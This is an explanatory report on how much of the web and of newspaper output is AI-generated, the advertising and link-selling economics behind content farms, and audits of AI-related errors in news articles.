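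Europol's report was about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video and sound, and it hardly dealt with written text. eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology* dates it to 28 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. Europol defined synthetic media as anything AI had generated or manipulated, which could include a retouched holiday photo.

Later accounts omitted these qualifications. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (October 2025) said Europol had estimated that 90% of online content "would be generated by AI by 2026". The same article reported a Graphite study of 65,000 web addresses, which found roughly equal numbers of AI-generated and human-written articles. The AI-generated share was far below 90%, even though the study covered only new articles.

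The 90% forecast was far too high for text, though counts of text can't settle the whole forecast because it also included pictures and video. The highest estimate for all pages in 2026 is about 24%, and the highest for new articles is about 50%. If half of new pages are AI-generated and pages disappear at random, the AI-generated share of all pages can never pass 50%. It could reach 90% only if nearly all new pages were AI-generated.

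### What the counts leave out

The largest omission from these estimates is template text, which detectors normally classify as human-written. The three million game stories that Narrative Science produced in 2012 would add almost nothing to any of the estimates, even if they were all still online. The same is true of the weather pages and company summaries that other programs assemble from data.

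The researchers' samples of human writing probably include some machine-written text. He, Govindan and colleagues took theirs from October 2014, when the Associated Press was already automating its earnings stories, and Visokay and colleagues took theirs from 2019 to 2021. The full machine-written share of the web must therefore be higher than 24%, but these studies give no way to tell by how much.

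Machine translation is another gap, since Pangram does not aim to flag it. He, Govindan and colleagues cite research showing that much of the web in less widely used languages is machine-translated.

The archive is also incomplete. Common Crawl can't collect text behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block its software, which excludes many major social media platforms. Pew Research Center adds that sites with paywalls are probably underrepresented. If people write most of the text on paywalled sites, the archive contains too little human writing and estimates of the AI share are too high. Many posts on the excluded social media platforms may be AI-generated, but the estimates don't count them. Common Crawl also misses some ordinary pages because it doesn't run the code that displays their text.

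Even on the pages that Common Crawl collects, the count largely misses short texts. A single review or comment is usually too short to pass the 500-character filter that Visokay and colleagues applied. A long comment thread can pass it, but the detector then classifies the whole page as one text, even if a chatbot wrote only a few of the comments.

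## Who fills websites with it, and why does it pay?

Most owners of AI-generated websites want money, either from the pages themselves or from the customers they bring in. He and Govindan checked 10,070 sites they had classified as AI-generated and 13,851 others for paid products or services, advertising, and affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a visitor buys something. They found a clear financial incentive on 79.6% of the AI-generated sites and 59.9% of the others. Few personal or organisational sites were AI-generated, perhaps because their owners worry about their reputation or have nothing to gain.

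The 79.6% includes the sites of plumbers and clinics, so it doesn't mean that four out of five AI-generated sites are spam. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model categorized the sites from at most three pages each. Among sites that He and Govindan found through how-to searches on Bing, AI-generated sites were about as likely as others to have a financial incentive.

He and Govindan could find no visible motive for 13.8% of the AI-generated editorial sites in their main sample, such as blogs on bird care, gemstones and the rules of board games. Many seemed to be hobby projects, new sites or abandoned ones.

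### Businesses that need a website

Even a bare website may bring a heating contractor a job, though the contractor earns nothing from people reading about boilers. He and Govindan also found many AI-generated sites for businesses in emerging markets, with addresses in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Pakistan and the Philippines. Paid plans from several AI website builders cost between $20 and $120 per site, so a single repair could cover the expense.

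These owners have little reason to deceive anyone, and a customer can judge a contractor by the repair. The risk comes from the articles they add to attract visitors. The Australian tour operator whose website recommended non-existent hot springs was selling tours, and published the article only to interest travellers.

### How a visit becomes advertising income

Other sites earn money from each visit by showing ads. When someone opens a page, code from an advertising network sends out an ad request, which offers the empty space on the page for sale. Advertisers' software bids for it in a fraction of a second, and the winning ad appears. The network keeps part of the payment and passes the rest to the site's owner. Advertisers often choose the kind of reader they want and the highest price they will pay, but not the site.

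A company can therefore pay for a false story without knowing it. In October 2025 an AI-generated site called News 24 claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship over the half-time performer. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found advertisements on the story for brands including Expedia, AT&T and YouTube. It had earlier counted 141 major brands advertising on such sites over two months.

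He and Govindan compared how AI-generated and other sites earn money. Google AdSense and Ezoic are advertising services that accept small publishers.

| Found on the site | AI-generated sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google AdSense | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Ezoic | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| More selective or higher-paying ad services | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Subscription or donation links | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Tools for newsletters and building an audience | 2.3% | 7.1% |

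The last two gaps appear in every category of site, so the mix of businesses and blogs doesn't explain them. He and Govindan conclude that AI-generated sites tend to rely on one-off visits. The ads on a bad recipe page have already loaded even if the reader leaves after ten seconds, whereas a newspaper loses subscribers when it disappoints them.

An owner who doesn't need readers to come back can earn more by covering every question that someone might type into a search engine. The 18 sites with invented authors that share one AdSense account do this. Each has between 8,358 and 26,316 posts, and the average is about 16,000. A person writing five posts a day would need almost nine years to write that many.

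AI-generated sites were about twice as likely as others to share an AdSense account with another site in the sample (17.3% against 8.8%). The true shares must be higher, because an owner's other sites may not have been in the sample. Some groups of sites sharing an account or affiliate tag included sites that were not AI-generated, so some owners apparently use language models for only some of their sites.

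Monthly ad requests from low-quality AI pages more than quadrupled in 2026, from 184 million in January to 834 million in September, according to figures from the advertising measurement firm DoubleVerify cited in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many of these sites as a year earlier, while their total traffic quadrupled. Average traffic per site therefore fell by at least a fifth, which is consistent with new sites competing for the same readers.

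An ad request only offers a space for sale, and one page can send several requests. DoubleVerify may also have become better at recognising these pages, which would exaggerate the growth. As a rough guide to the sums involved, if advertisers had filled all 834 million spaces in September at an assumed price of $1 per thousand, they would have paid $834,000 before the networks took their share.

### What one article has to earn

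An article breaks even when its advertising income equals its cost:

> page views needed = cost of the article ÷ income per page view

Suppose an owner pays $120 for a website plan, the highest price He and Govindan mention, and uses it to publish 300 articles. Each article then costs 40 cents. Having one person check a 300-word article would add about $10 at the rate Thomson and Reiter paid their checkers. The advertising rates in the table are assumptions and cover all the ads on a page together. Real rates vary with the subject and the reader's country.

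| Assumed income per 1,000 page views | Views needed without a check | Views needed with a check |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 400 | 10,400 |
| $5 | 80 | 2,080 |
| $10 | 40 | 1,040 |

The view counts are only as accurate as the assumed rate, but the ratio between the last two columns stays the same whatever the rate. A checked article costs 26 times as much, so it needs 26 times as many readers. The difference would be even larger for an owner with 16,000 posts on one site, who probably pays less than 40 cents for each.

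The cost of checking may be the main reason why content farms publish so many errors. An article on an obscure subject can pay for itself with 80 visits if nobody reads it before publication, but it needs about 2,000 if a person has to check it. A reliable publisher would avoid subjects that attract fewer visits than that, which leaves them almost entirely to content farms.

### Links for sale and second-hand addresses

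Some sites hardly need human readers. In one study, He and Govindan found 32 nearly identical AI-generated sites with blogs on subjects such as jewellery, lifestyle and science. None carried ads or affiliate links, but all linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network through which website owners buy links to improve their position in search results. The articles only provide a place for these links, so a researcher who looked just for advertising would have missed the reason for the sites.

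The sites were identifiable because their software sent the same three unusual database queries. He and Govindan found 270 groups of AI-generated sites with identical sets of web software, 1,094 sites in all. Shared software is weaker evidence of a common owner than a shared advertising account, because 93 of those groups used the same software as sites that were not AI-generated.

Buying an established site is another way to get visitors. Other sites still link to its address, and search engines may still treat it as trusted. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) describes Clickout Media as specialising in "parasite SEO", which means using an existing site's reputation to get new pages into search results. On one gaming site, the new writer had an AI-generated portrait, biography and articles, according to Press Gazette's *Staff journalists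 sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers*. The biography presented him as a betting analyst, which suggests that the site's owners wanted readers who might gamble.

A web address can be valuable even after its site has closed. Of the 2,470 AI-generated sites that He and Govindan found through Bing, 1,669 had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. About a third of these had previously been empty or had apparently gone offline from 2020 to 2022, compared with about 6% of sites that were not AI-generated. CGS.org, for example, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted blog posts on topics ranging from weather to tattoos.

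One entrepreneur in Serbia operated more than 2,000 revived sites, including the former addresses of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and an official Vatican website, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*. 404 Media's *A beloved tech blog TUAW is now publishing AI articles* reports that the new owners of TUAW, a defunct blog about Apple products, ran its old articles through a summarising tool and published the results as the site's archive.

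Some takeovers are less visible. The Indian Defence Review's website used to carry peer-reviewed articles about the Indian military. It now publishes stories about signs of Atlantis and how to clean windows, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *When the pink slime researchers become the pink slime*. The magazine found that the site resembled many others traced to an Algerian search-marketing firm.

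Most of the older AI-generated sites in the Bing sample had never gone offline. He and Govindan compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 883 of them. Binoculars flagged 5.4% of the earlier pages and 65.3% of the later ones as AI-generated. Sites that switched also seem to have published faster. Among sites with enough archived pages to compare, the typical AI-generated site had 2.3 times as many new pages in the archive after ChatGPT's release as before, while the typical other site had 0.7 times as many.

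Readers could easily miss a change like the one at employeebenefitscenter.net, which kept the same author name and subjects while its articles became more formulaic and their median length fell from 474 words to 373. The text alone doesn't show whether the site had a new owner or the old one had found a cheaper way to produce articles.

### Brown Brothers Media

Brown Brothers Media bought publications that were struggling but still had a recognised name and readers. The Australian brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown started the company in the early 2020s with a few sites, several of them their own. They set it up in Vietnam, where living costs and wages were low, and hired many freelance writers in Southeast Asia, according to AV Club's *Read This*.

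*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that, according to former insiders who spoke to the technology news site Futurism, the company fired a large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that the company bought more sites as it automated more of the writing. Its purchases included the vegan magazine VegOut, Space Daily, and Silicon Canals, which covered European technology companies.

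The company presented these purchases as a rescue. In *Expanding Our Network*, Brown wrote that the company did not buy sites "to strip them for parts" and that it invested in their editorial quality. Maggie Ortlieb, who founded the magazine VegOut and ran it for about ten years before selling it, said the new owners had made it "just another AI-written content website".

Harrison Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across the network. The company claimed more than 50 million monthly page views in 2025, a figure outsiders can't easily check. Brown Brothers Media's *Editorial Guidelines* list display advertising as its main source of income. At the rates assumed in the break-even table, 50 million monthly views would bring in $50,000 to $500,000.

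The investigation, published on 17 September 2026, found plagiarism, invented first-hand accounts and fake authors with false credentials. The sites also ran many slightly different versions of the same story. Each version was another chance to appear in Google News, where the network's articles often held the top places.

According to AV Club, the company admitted to using AI to varying degrees, while Futurism concluded that much of the material was entirely AI-generated. The company had already stated in its guidelines, last updated in May 2026, that AI helps with research and drafting, that human editors check and approve every article, and that nobody uses AI to fabricate quotes or first-hand reporting. Checking every article would have been a lot of work for the staff of "25+" that Brown had described. For every 1,000 articles a month, each person would have had to check 40, even if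 the designers and developers helped.

The network deleted large numbers of articles after Futurism began asking questions. Brown Brothers Media had said it was updating or removing old articles that fell short of its standards. Some of the deletions may have been part of that work, but the timing makes it unlikely that all of them were.

Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company had stopped publishing by 30 September, at least temporarily, and that most of its traffic seemed to come from Google. Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), a Greek summary of the affair, says that the sites had disappeared from Google News and that even a search for their names no longer found them. If the company could no longer reach readers through Google, each new article would have cost money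 and earned almost nothing.

### How many AI news sites are there?

NewsGuard announced in March 2026 that it had identified 3,006 "AI content farms", more than twice as many as a year earlier. It counts a news or information site as one if AI produced a substantial portion of the content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader is likely to assume that people wrote it. Pangram's detector finds candidate sites, and NewsGuard's analysts review them to remove false positives.

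NewsGuard said its list was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month, but in June it still gave the total as 3,006 sites in 16 languages, so its public figure seems to lag behind its findings. The growth rate also depends partly on how hard the company looks. If the list only doubled over the previous year, it gained about 125 sites a month on average, and the new automated search may explain some of the increase since then. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers, which gives it a commercial reason to stress the problem but also a reason to avoid false accusations.

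A French count is five times as high as NewsGuard's, although it covers only one language. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the journalist Jean-Marc Manach had identified more than 15,000 French-language news sites that use generative AI. He began after Google's alert service kept sending him to unfamiliar sites whose journalists did not exist. The sites' articles were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, or AI-generated paraphrases of other journalists' work. The two totals are not directly comparable because Manach did not apply a formal test like NewsGuard's.

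The French figure suggests that NewsGuard has found only a small part of the total. Even He and Govindan's random sample contained 8,526 AI-generated sites, though most were probably not news sites. Manach also found that fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites, an average of at least 25 each. An advertising network could therefore affect thousands of sites by closing the accounts of a few hundred people, if it could identify those people and they didn't open new accounts.

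### Political and state-linked networks

A political network can achieve its purpose even if its articles lose money. NewsGuard attributes 358 of the sites on its list, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. These sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe and publish false and misleading stories.

Running such a network no longer takes a large staff. In 2024 Nieman Lab highlighted a report on John Mark Dougan, who had built more than 160 fake news sites from an apartment full of servers. He used ChatGPT and other commercial tools to fill the sites with tens of thousands of articles. Many were based on real events, which presumably made the sites look more like ordinary newspapers.

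The number of sites is a poor measure of how many people they reach. NewsGuard's announcement gives no visitor figures for the 358 sites. A fake local paper may have almost no regular readers but still have influence if someone with a larger audience repeats one of its stories. NewsGuard describes one such case involving CitizenWatchReport, an AI content farm that it doesn't attribute to Storm-1516. The site published a false claim that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated it, and then social media accounts with large American audiences spread it. Most people who saw the claim probably never visited the site, so a count of its visitors would not include them.

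Domestic political groups have also experimented with automated news. In *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, James reports on a site with ties to a super PAC, an American political fund that can raise unlimited donations. The site's bots interviewed real people, which gave it original quotations that content farms normally lack.

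## How much do newspapers use it, and how often is it wrong?

Newspapers also publish AI-generated text, although their editors are supposed to check it. The largest count so far is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, an audit by Jenna Russell and seven co-authors. Between 15 June and 15 September 2025, they collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers and ran them through the detector Pangram. It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, for a total of 9.1%.

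False alarms can explain very few of the 17,059 articles that Pangram flagged in the main sample. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles that three national newspapers had published before December 2022, or 0.1%. At that rate, the main sample would contain fewer than 200 false flags. The mixed label is harder to interpret. Russell and her co-authors also used it for articles that Pangram called "possibly" or "likely" AI, and it doesn't show whether a model wrote two paragraphs or only polished them.

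The 9.1% is a share of articles regardless of how many people read them, so a story in a small-town paper counts as much as one in the New York Times. Among articles from papers with known circulation, about 40% came from papers that print 7,000 copies or fewer. The sample also leaves out most newspapers without an active news feed, because the researchers needed feeds to collect articles automatically.

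### Which papers and which subjects

| Articles | AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| **Topic** | |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Religion | 5.3% |
| Crime and law | 5.2% |
| War and conflict | 4.3% |
| **Print circulation** | |
| Below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| **Language** | |
| English | 8.0% |
| Other languages | 31.0% |
| **Owner and topic** | |
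| Advance Publications, weather | 81% |
| Boone Newsmedia, science and technology | 67.7% |
| Boone Newsmedia, lifestyle and leisure | 55.7% |
| CherryRoad Media, sport | 37.8% |
| Lee Enterprises, foreign policy | 15.4% |

Weather has the highest figure of any topic, but Russell and her co-authors describe that figure as an average AI likelihood. This is the mean of the detector's scores, which may differ from the share of weather articles flagged. Much of the weather figure may come from one owner, because the byline "Advance Local Weather Alerts" appeared on 404 of the articles that ran in more than one place, and the whole sample had only about 1,400 weather articles.

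Weather articles were too few to account for much of the 9.1%. Crime stories were flagged at a low rate, but there were about 20,000 of them, so they contributed over a thousand flagged articles, compared with roughly 400 on the weather. A reader is therefore more likely to find AI text in a story about a court case than in a forecast, even though a forecast is much easier to check against data.

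The topic figures are approximate because a language model sorted the articles, and it agreed with human readers 77% of the time. Figures for a single owner's articles on a single topic can rest on as few as five articles. Still, the differences between owners are large. More than 15% of all articles from Boone and CherryRoad were flagged, compared with under 1% at Hearst.

A minority of small papers use AI heavily and pull up the average. At the average paper with a circulation below 100,000, Pangram flagged 8.5% of articles for AI use, but at the median paper it flagged only 2.9%. One outlet, Argonaut, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. Among the 24 larger papers, the average was 5.0% and the median 1.8%. Only about half of the newspapers had circulation figures, most of them from around 2019.

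Machine translation of human-written stories probably doesn't explain the 31% rate in other languages, unless newspapers use software that leaves much stronger traces than GPT-4.1. About four fifths of the flagged non-English articles were in Spanish. Russell and her co-authors had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into twelve languages, and Pangram flagged only 4 of the 100 human-written ones after translation into Spanish. Some newspapers are probably using AI to generate or rewrite stories in Spanish.

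Some evidence also suggests that newspapers use AI to rework one another's stories. Of the articles that appeared in several papers in nearly identical form, 3.1% were AI-generated, compared with 14.3% of those that were only similar. Some editors running agency reports through a language model before publishing them could explain this difference, but so could several papers editing an AI-generated original by hand.

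The audit also followed ten reporters who had at least three flagged articles in the main sample and had been publishing since before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged almost none of their older work, 15.7% of their articles from 2023 and 40.4% of those from 2025. For the most prolific of them, the 2025 figure was 90.1%. The researchers chose these ten because they used AI, so the figures don't show how common AI use is among reporters in general. But the low rate in their older work makes it unlikely that Pangram was reacting to their natural style.

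### Guest columns

At the biggest national papers, AI text is more common in opinion pieces than in news. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, and 0.7% of their other articles. Most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI writing. Much of the use came from politicians, executives and scientists writing as guests, while the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. Russell and her co-authors suggest that guests lack the support and routines of a newsroom.

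A year later the news site Semafor checked 310 guest columns that the same three papers published over a month. According to beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026), Pangram attributed at least 80% of the text to AI in ten of the columns and a smaller part in another 40, which together make up 16% of the total. The earlier figure of 4.6% also covered regular columnists, who rarely use AI, so the two figures don't show how much AI use grew among guest writers.

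Staff writers can cause the same problem. In June 2026 the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel suspended columns by its former editor-in-chief, who admitted that he had used AI to write opinion pieces without saying so. A few days earlier, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung had learned, only after publication, that a guest article by the premier of the state of Thuringia was partly written by AI, according to DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026).

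### Later counts and other countries

The American team now runs a website that tracks the same newspapers. AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025) announced in June 2026 that the team had added articles up to 12 June and rechecked everything with a newer version of Pangram. The announcement gives no new overall share, so the 9.1% from 2025 remains the best figure for American newspapers, though it may well be too low now.

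*From Perceptions To Evidence* (Ozdemir, 2026), the first audit of Turkish news, found far less. Ozdemir trained a classifier on articles from 2021 and on versions that ChatGPT had revised. The classifier flagged about 2.5% of more than 3,500 articles that three major Turkish outlets published between 2023 and 2026. But it also misclassified about 3% of test articles, with the errors split evenly between human and ChatGPT-revised articles, so it should wrongly flag roughly 3% of human articles.

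Those flags could therefore all be mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (2.5% − 3%) ÷ (97% − 3%), which is slightly below zero. The share also stayed about the same from year to year, whereas real use of AI would probably have grown. But the classifier learned only from one recent model's careful revisions and may miss articles that another model wrote from scratch, so the study doesn't show that Turkish newspapers use less AI than American ones.

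Ozdemir describes one likely case of a newspaper printing AI-generated text with errors. In January 2026 a Turkish newspaper printed a line-up for Fenerbahçe's football match against Aston Villa that included players who had already left the club. When he asked ChatGPT for a Fenerbahçe line-up, it named almost the same players. An out-of-date squad is the sort of error a model makes when it relies on its training data, though this doesn't prove that the newspaper used one.

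There is no comparable count for Britain, but Press Gazette reports that most national news brands there do not use AI to write stories for publication. Reach, a large newspaper group, uses it to rewrite stories for its other titles and to turn weather bulletins into news. Newsquest, a local newspaper group, uses it to write stories from press releases.

### An error in 41 of 100 articles

Russell and her co-authors manually reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and in 5 of the human-labelled ones. They call all such claims "hallucinations", even those in articles that people apparently wrote.

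They say little about how they checked the claims, but their published examples show them comparing articles with outside sources. One article gave June 2030 as the expiry date of a government programme, but the correct year was 2027. In another, about a county board meeting, most of the quotations were paraphrases or slight misquotations that did not appear in the meeting's transcript. A newspaper's article about its own history said that it prints five days a week, but it prints twice a week.

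A fourth example is less clear. An article gave the share of adult women on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, as 52% instead of 19%. The sentence begins "We know that", which sounds like speech, so the reporter may have accurately quoted someone who was wrong. But the same article called Donald Trump the "former President" in 2025, which does look like an error from a model trained on older text.

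With only 100 articles in each group, the true error rates could plausibly be from 32% to 51% for AI-generated articles and from 2% to 11% for human-written ones. Even at 32% and 11%, the AI-generated articles would have nearly three times the error rate, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

AI may not have caused all of the extra errors. The AI-generated articles came disproportionately from certain owners and topics, and the researchers don't report matching the two groups of articles by newspaper. A newspaper that uses AI heavily may also have fewer editors, so it would print more mistakes whether or not AI wrote the stories. The researchers also don't say whether the reviewers knew how each article was labeled. If they did, they could have searched some articles harder than others. Two co-authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote Pangram's technical report, and the company benefits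 if AI text looks common and unreliable.

The check also counts each faulty article once, whether it contains a wrong date or a page of invented quotations. It covered no mixed articles, so it can't show how risky it is to have a model edit a reporter's draft. That may be the more common use, since 55% of the writers with any flagged work published mainly mixed articles.

If the two rates held for the whole sample, about 4,000 AI-generated articles and 8,500 human-written ones would contain an error. AI-generated articles would then be about a third of the faulty articles, though only 5% of the total. Most faulty articles would still be human-written because people wrote far more of the sample.

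Readers usually couldn't take the difference into account, because they didn't know which stories involved AI. Russell and her co-authors looked at 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only 7 disclosed any use of AI. They could find no public AI policy for 186 of the newspapers. Twelve allowed AI under certain conditions, and two banned it, although Pangram had flagged an article from each of them.

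### How errors got past the editors

CNET, an American technology site, used an in-house AI tool to produce 77 short explainers on personal finance, about 1% of its output, according to MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*. The editor-in-chief said a human editor had reviewed each one before publication, Vice reported. But in 2023, after the news site Futurism pointed out errors in one article, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41.

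CNET corrected 41 of its AI-written articles, more than half of them, but only a small number needed substantial changes, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Others had incomplete company names or vague wording, and CNET also edited some for plagiarism. The number of corrections therefore doesn't show how many articles misled readers about money.

Still, some of the mistakes mattered. The Desk found that one correction ran to more than 160 words and changed "APR" to "APY". APR, the annual percentage rate, normally leaves out interest on earlier interest, and APY, the annual percentage yield, includes it. At 1% a month, the APR is 12% and the APY is about 12.7%. An editor who reads for style will see nothing wrong with either abbreviation. To catch the error, the editor has to work out which one the sentence needs, and has little reason to do so when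 the text explains a basic subject smoothly.

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement with an AI-generated list of recommended books that it hadn't checked. More than half of the books didn't exist. One was *Tidewater*, supposedly a novel by Isabel Allende, according to 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the same supplement.

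Apparently nobody looked up the titles at any stage. The writer admitted that he had used AI for research and not checked the results, according to Fortune (2025). He sold his work to King Features, a Hearst company that supplies newspapers with ready-made material. King Features passed it on to the owner of the Sun-Times, which distributed it. The owner's spokesman told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the supplement, or such inserts in the past (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*).

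Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) notes that the paper had recently cut its editorial staff by 20%, but the cuts may not explain the mistake, because the practice of printing inserts unread was apparently older. This worked well enough while suppliers could be relied on to recommend real books. It also lets a newspaper publish AI text without any of its own journalists using AI. Hearst's low rate in the audit doesn't cover what its subsidiary sells to others.

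AI-generated text also reaches newspapers through press releases. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026), an analysis for Pangram, found AI text in 48% of the releases on the distribution service PR Newswire in June 2026, about double the rate a year earlier. AI-written releases from real companies may be accurate, but Press Gazette found that British publications had run fake AI-generated releases from public relations agencies more than 1,000 times, often with AI-generated pictures of spokespeople who did not exist. Quotes from such spokespeople would be fabricated even if a reporter copied them exactly.

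Some AI text gets into human reporting through quotations. Russell and her co-authors found an apparently AI-generated quotation in 3.4% of the articles that Pangram judged human-written and that contained long quotations. This figure is rough because the detector is less reliable on short passages.

### The case for using it

Supporters of automated news argue that it can cover matches and places that reporters don't. The best evidence of a benefit comes from stories written with templates. The Associated Press's automated earnings stories, for example, increased trading in small companies' shares. Nobody seems to have measured a similar benefit from language models in newsrooms.

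Columbia Journalism Review reports that AI-built local newsletters from the American publisher Patch have a million subscribers, and presents them as a tool for building communities rather than as hard-nosed journalism. In a town without a newspaper, even a reminder about a school fair may be useful. The subscriber count suggests there is demand for the newsletters, but it doesn't show how often they are right.

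Public meetings are harder to cover automatically because the reports need quotations and judgment about what mattered. The county board article in the audit got the quotations wrong even though a transcript existed. A program could have searched the transcript for each quotation in seconds and sent any that were missing to an editor. A newspaper that can't send a reporter to a meeting could therefore offer a useful generated summary, provided it runs this check and someone acts on the result.

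Speed is the other common argument. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) presents a system that turns raw data into an illustrated article, a job that can take a small newsroom team weeks. In a test, 53 people scored its articles and human-written ones without knowing which was which, and the developers report that readers found its articles compelling. The system also links each claim to its evidence, which shortens checking and so may matter more to an editor than readers' scores.

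Most journalists who use AI don't have it write whole articles. Ozdemir cites a 2025 survey in which 56% of British journalists used AI at work at least once a week, but only 10% used it for first drafts. More used it for research (22%) and headlines (16%). *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists summarising and answering questions among the main uses in newsrooms. These uses are probably safer than generating an article from a title, because a reporter who asks for a summary of a long court ruling can read the important passages before writing. However, nobody has compared the error rates directly.

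Translation could help readers whom English-language papers don't serve. Turkish journalists already use AI to translate foreign sources, and the American audit contained about 7,200 articles in Spanish. Neither fact shows whether the translations are accurate or whether more people follow local news because of them.

Cheaper production doesn't guarantee more local news either. CNET's editor-in-chief hoped that AI would give her staff more time for deeply researched stories, but a publisher can also spend the savings on more copies of the same story. King's College London reports that researchers found shared articles from regional and national offices were crowding out local reporting at Reach. They linked the decline in local reporting to a reorganisation that had moved editorial work out of local offices. When AI rewrites one story for many titles, no reporter has to visit any of the towns,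 and this kind of sharing becomes even cheaper.

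## Has the web as a whole become less accurate or less varied?

The broadest test of whether new web pages in general have become worse is a study that Dolezal and colleagues published in April 2026. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to sample 10,000 addresses that the Internet Archive had first saved that month, with at most one from any site. They kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words, and used the detector Pangram to estimate how much of the text was AI-generated or AI-assisted. Their estimate rose from almost nothing to about 35%.

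They then checked whether six other features of the pages rose or fell with the AI share. The table gives the correlation for each, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. The last column shows how many of the Americans surveyed for the study agreed that the change was happening.

| Feared change | What the study measured each month | Correlation with AI share | p-value | Americans who agreed |
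|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | Average similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| More false information | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 | 65.1% or 75.1% |
| Artificially cheerful writing | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
| Fewer links to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Longer texts that say less | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
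| One generic style | Overlap in letter sequences between pages | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

Only the increases in similarity and positive tone were significant. Both would remain significant after correcting for six tests (a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008). But these p-values are probably too low, because the AI share rose through most of the period. Anything else that changed steadily in those years, such as the number of small businesses going online, would correlate with it too.

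### Could the study have noticed more errors?

To measure accuracy, Dolezal and colleagues had a language model pick up to five checkable claims from a page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty people recruited online then each searched for evidence on the claims from five pages. This gave at most 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 judgments, or about 38 for each of the 33 monthly samples, from only seven or eight pages a month. About a fifth of the assignments overlapped, so the number of different claims was nearer 30 a month.

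Whether so few claims could reveal a problem depends on how much worse AI pages are. The overall error rate is:

> overall rate = human error rate + AI share × (AI error rate − human error rate)

Suppose that 5% of the claims on human-written pages are false, and that the AI share of pages rises steadily from 0 to 35%. If claims on AI pages are false at twice the rate, the overall rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. Among 38 claims, the expected number of false ones rises from 1.9 to 2.6. Chance alone would move the monthly count up or down by about 1.5, roughly twice the increase.

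With 33 months of data, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The next table shows how often it would exceed that threshold for different error rates on AI pages.

| False claims on AI pages | Overall rate at the end | Expected correlation | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (twice the human rate) | 6.75% | 0.14 | About 11% |
| 20% (four times) | 10.25% | 0.34 | About 50% |
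| 40% (eight times) | 17.25% | 0.58 | About 95% |

So the study would probably have missed a doubling but caught an eightfold increase. The 5% is an assumption, but even if 10% of human claims were false, the chance of noticing a doubling would be only about 19%. All these chances are slightly too high, because they were calculated as if the 38 claims, which came from a handful of pages, were independent.

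The correlation was slightly negative but not statistically significant, with a 95% range from about −0.50 to 0.16. That range includes the correlation expected if AI pages had twice as many provably false claims as human ones, but not the one expected if they had four times as many. So AI pages probably didn't have four times as many, unless something else was making new pages more accurate at the same time.

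Comparing AI pages directly with human pages would have been a better test of accuracy. With the same 1,250 judgments, it would have detected a doubling about two times in three. Dolezal and colleagues compared the pages this way for similarity and tone, but tested accuracy only through the monthly totals.

Their definition of an error is also narrow. A claim counted as false only if a checker found reliable evidence against it, and the checkers spent an average of less than two minutes on each claim. If a page says an unknown plumber has served 4,000 homes, the likely verdict is "not enough evidence", which doesn't add to the error rate. The Star's *Artificial Internet* (2026) quotes Dolezal as saying that AI could be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims". He also suggested that the web may never have been very accurate.

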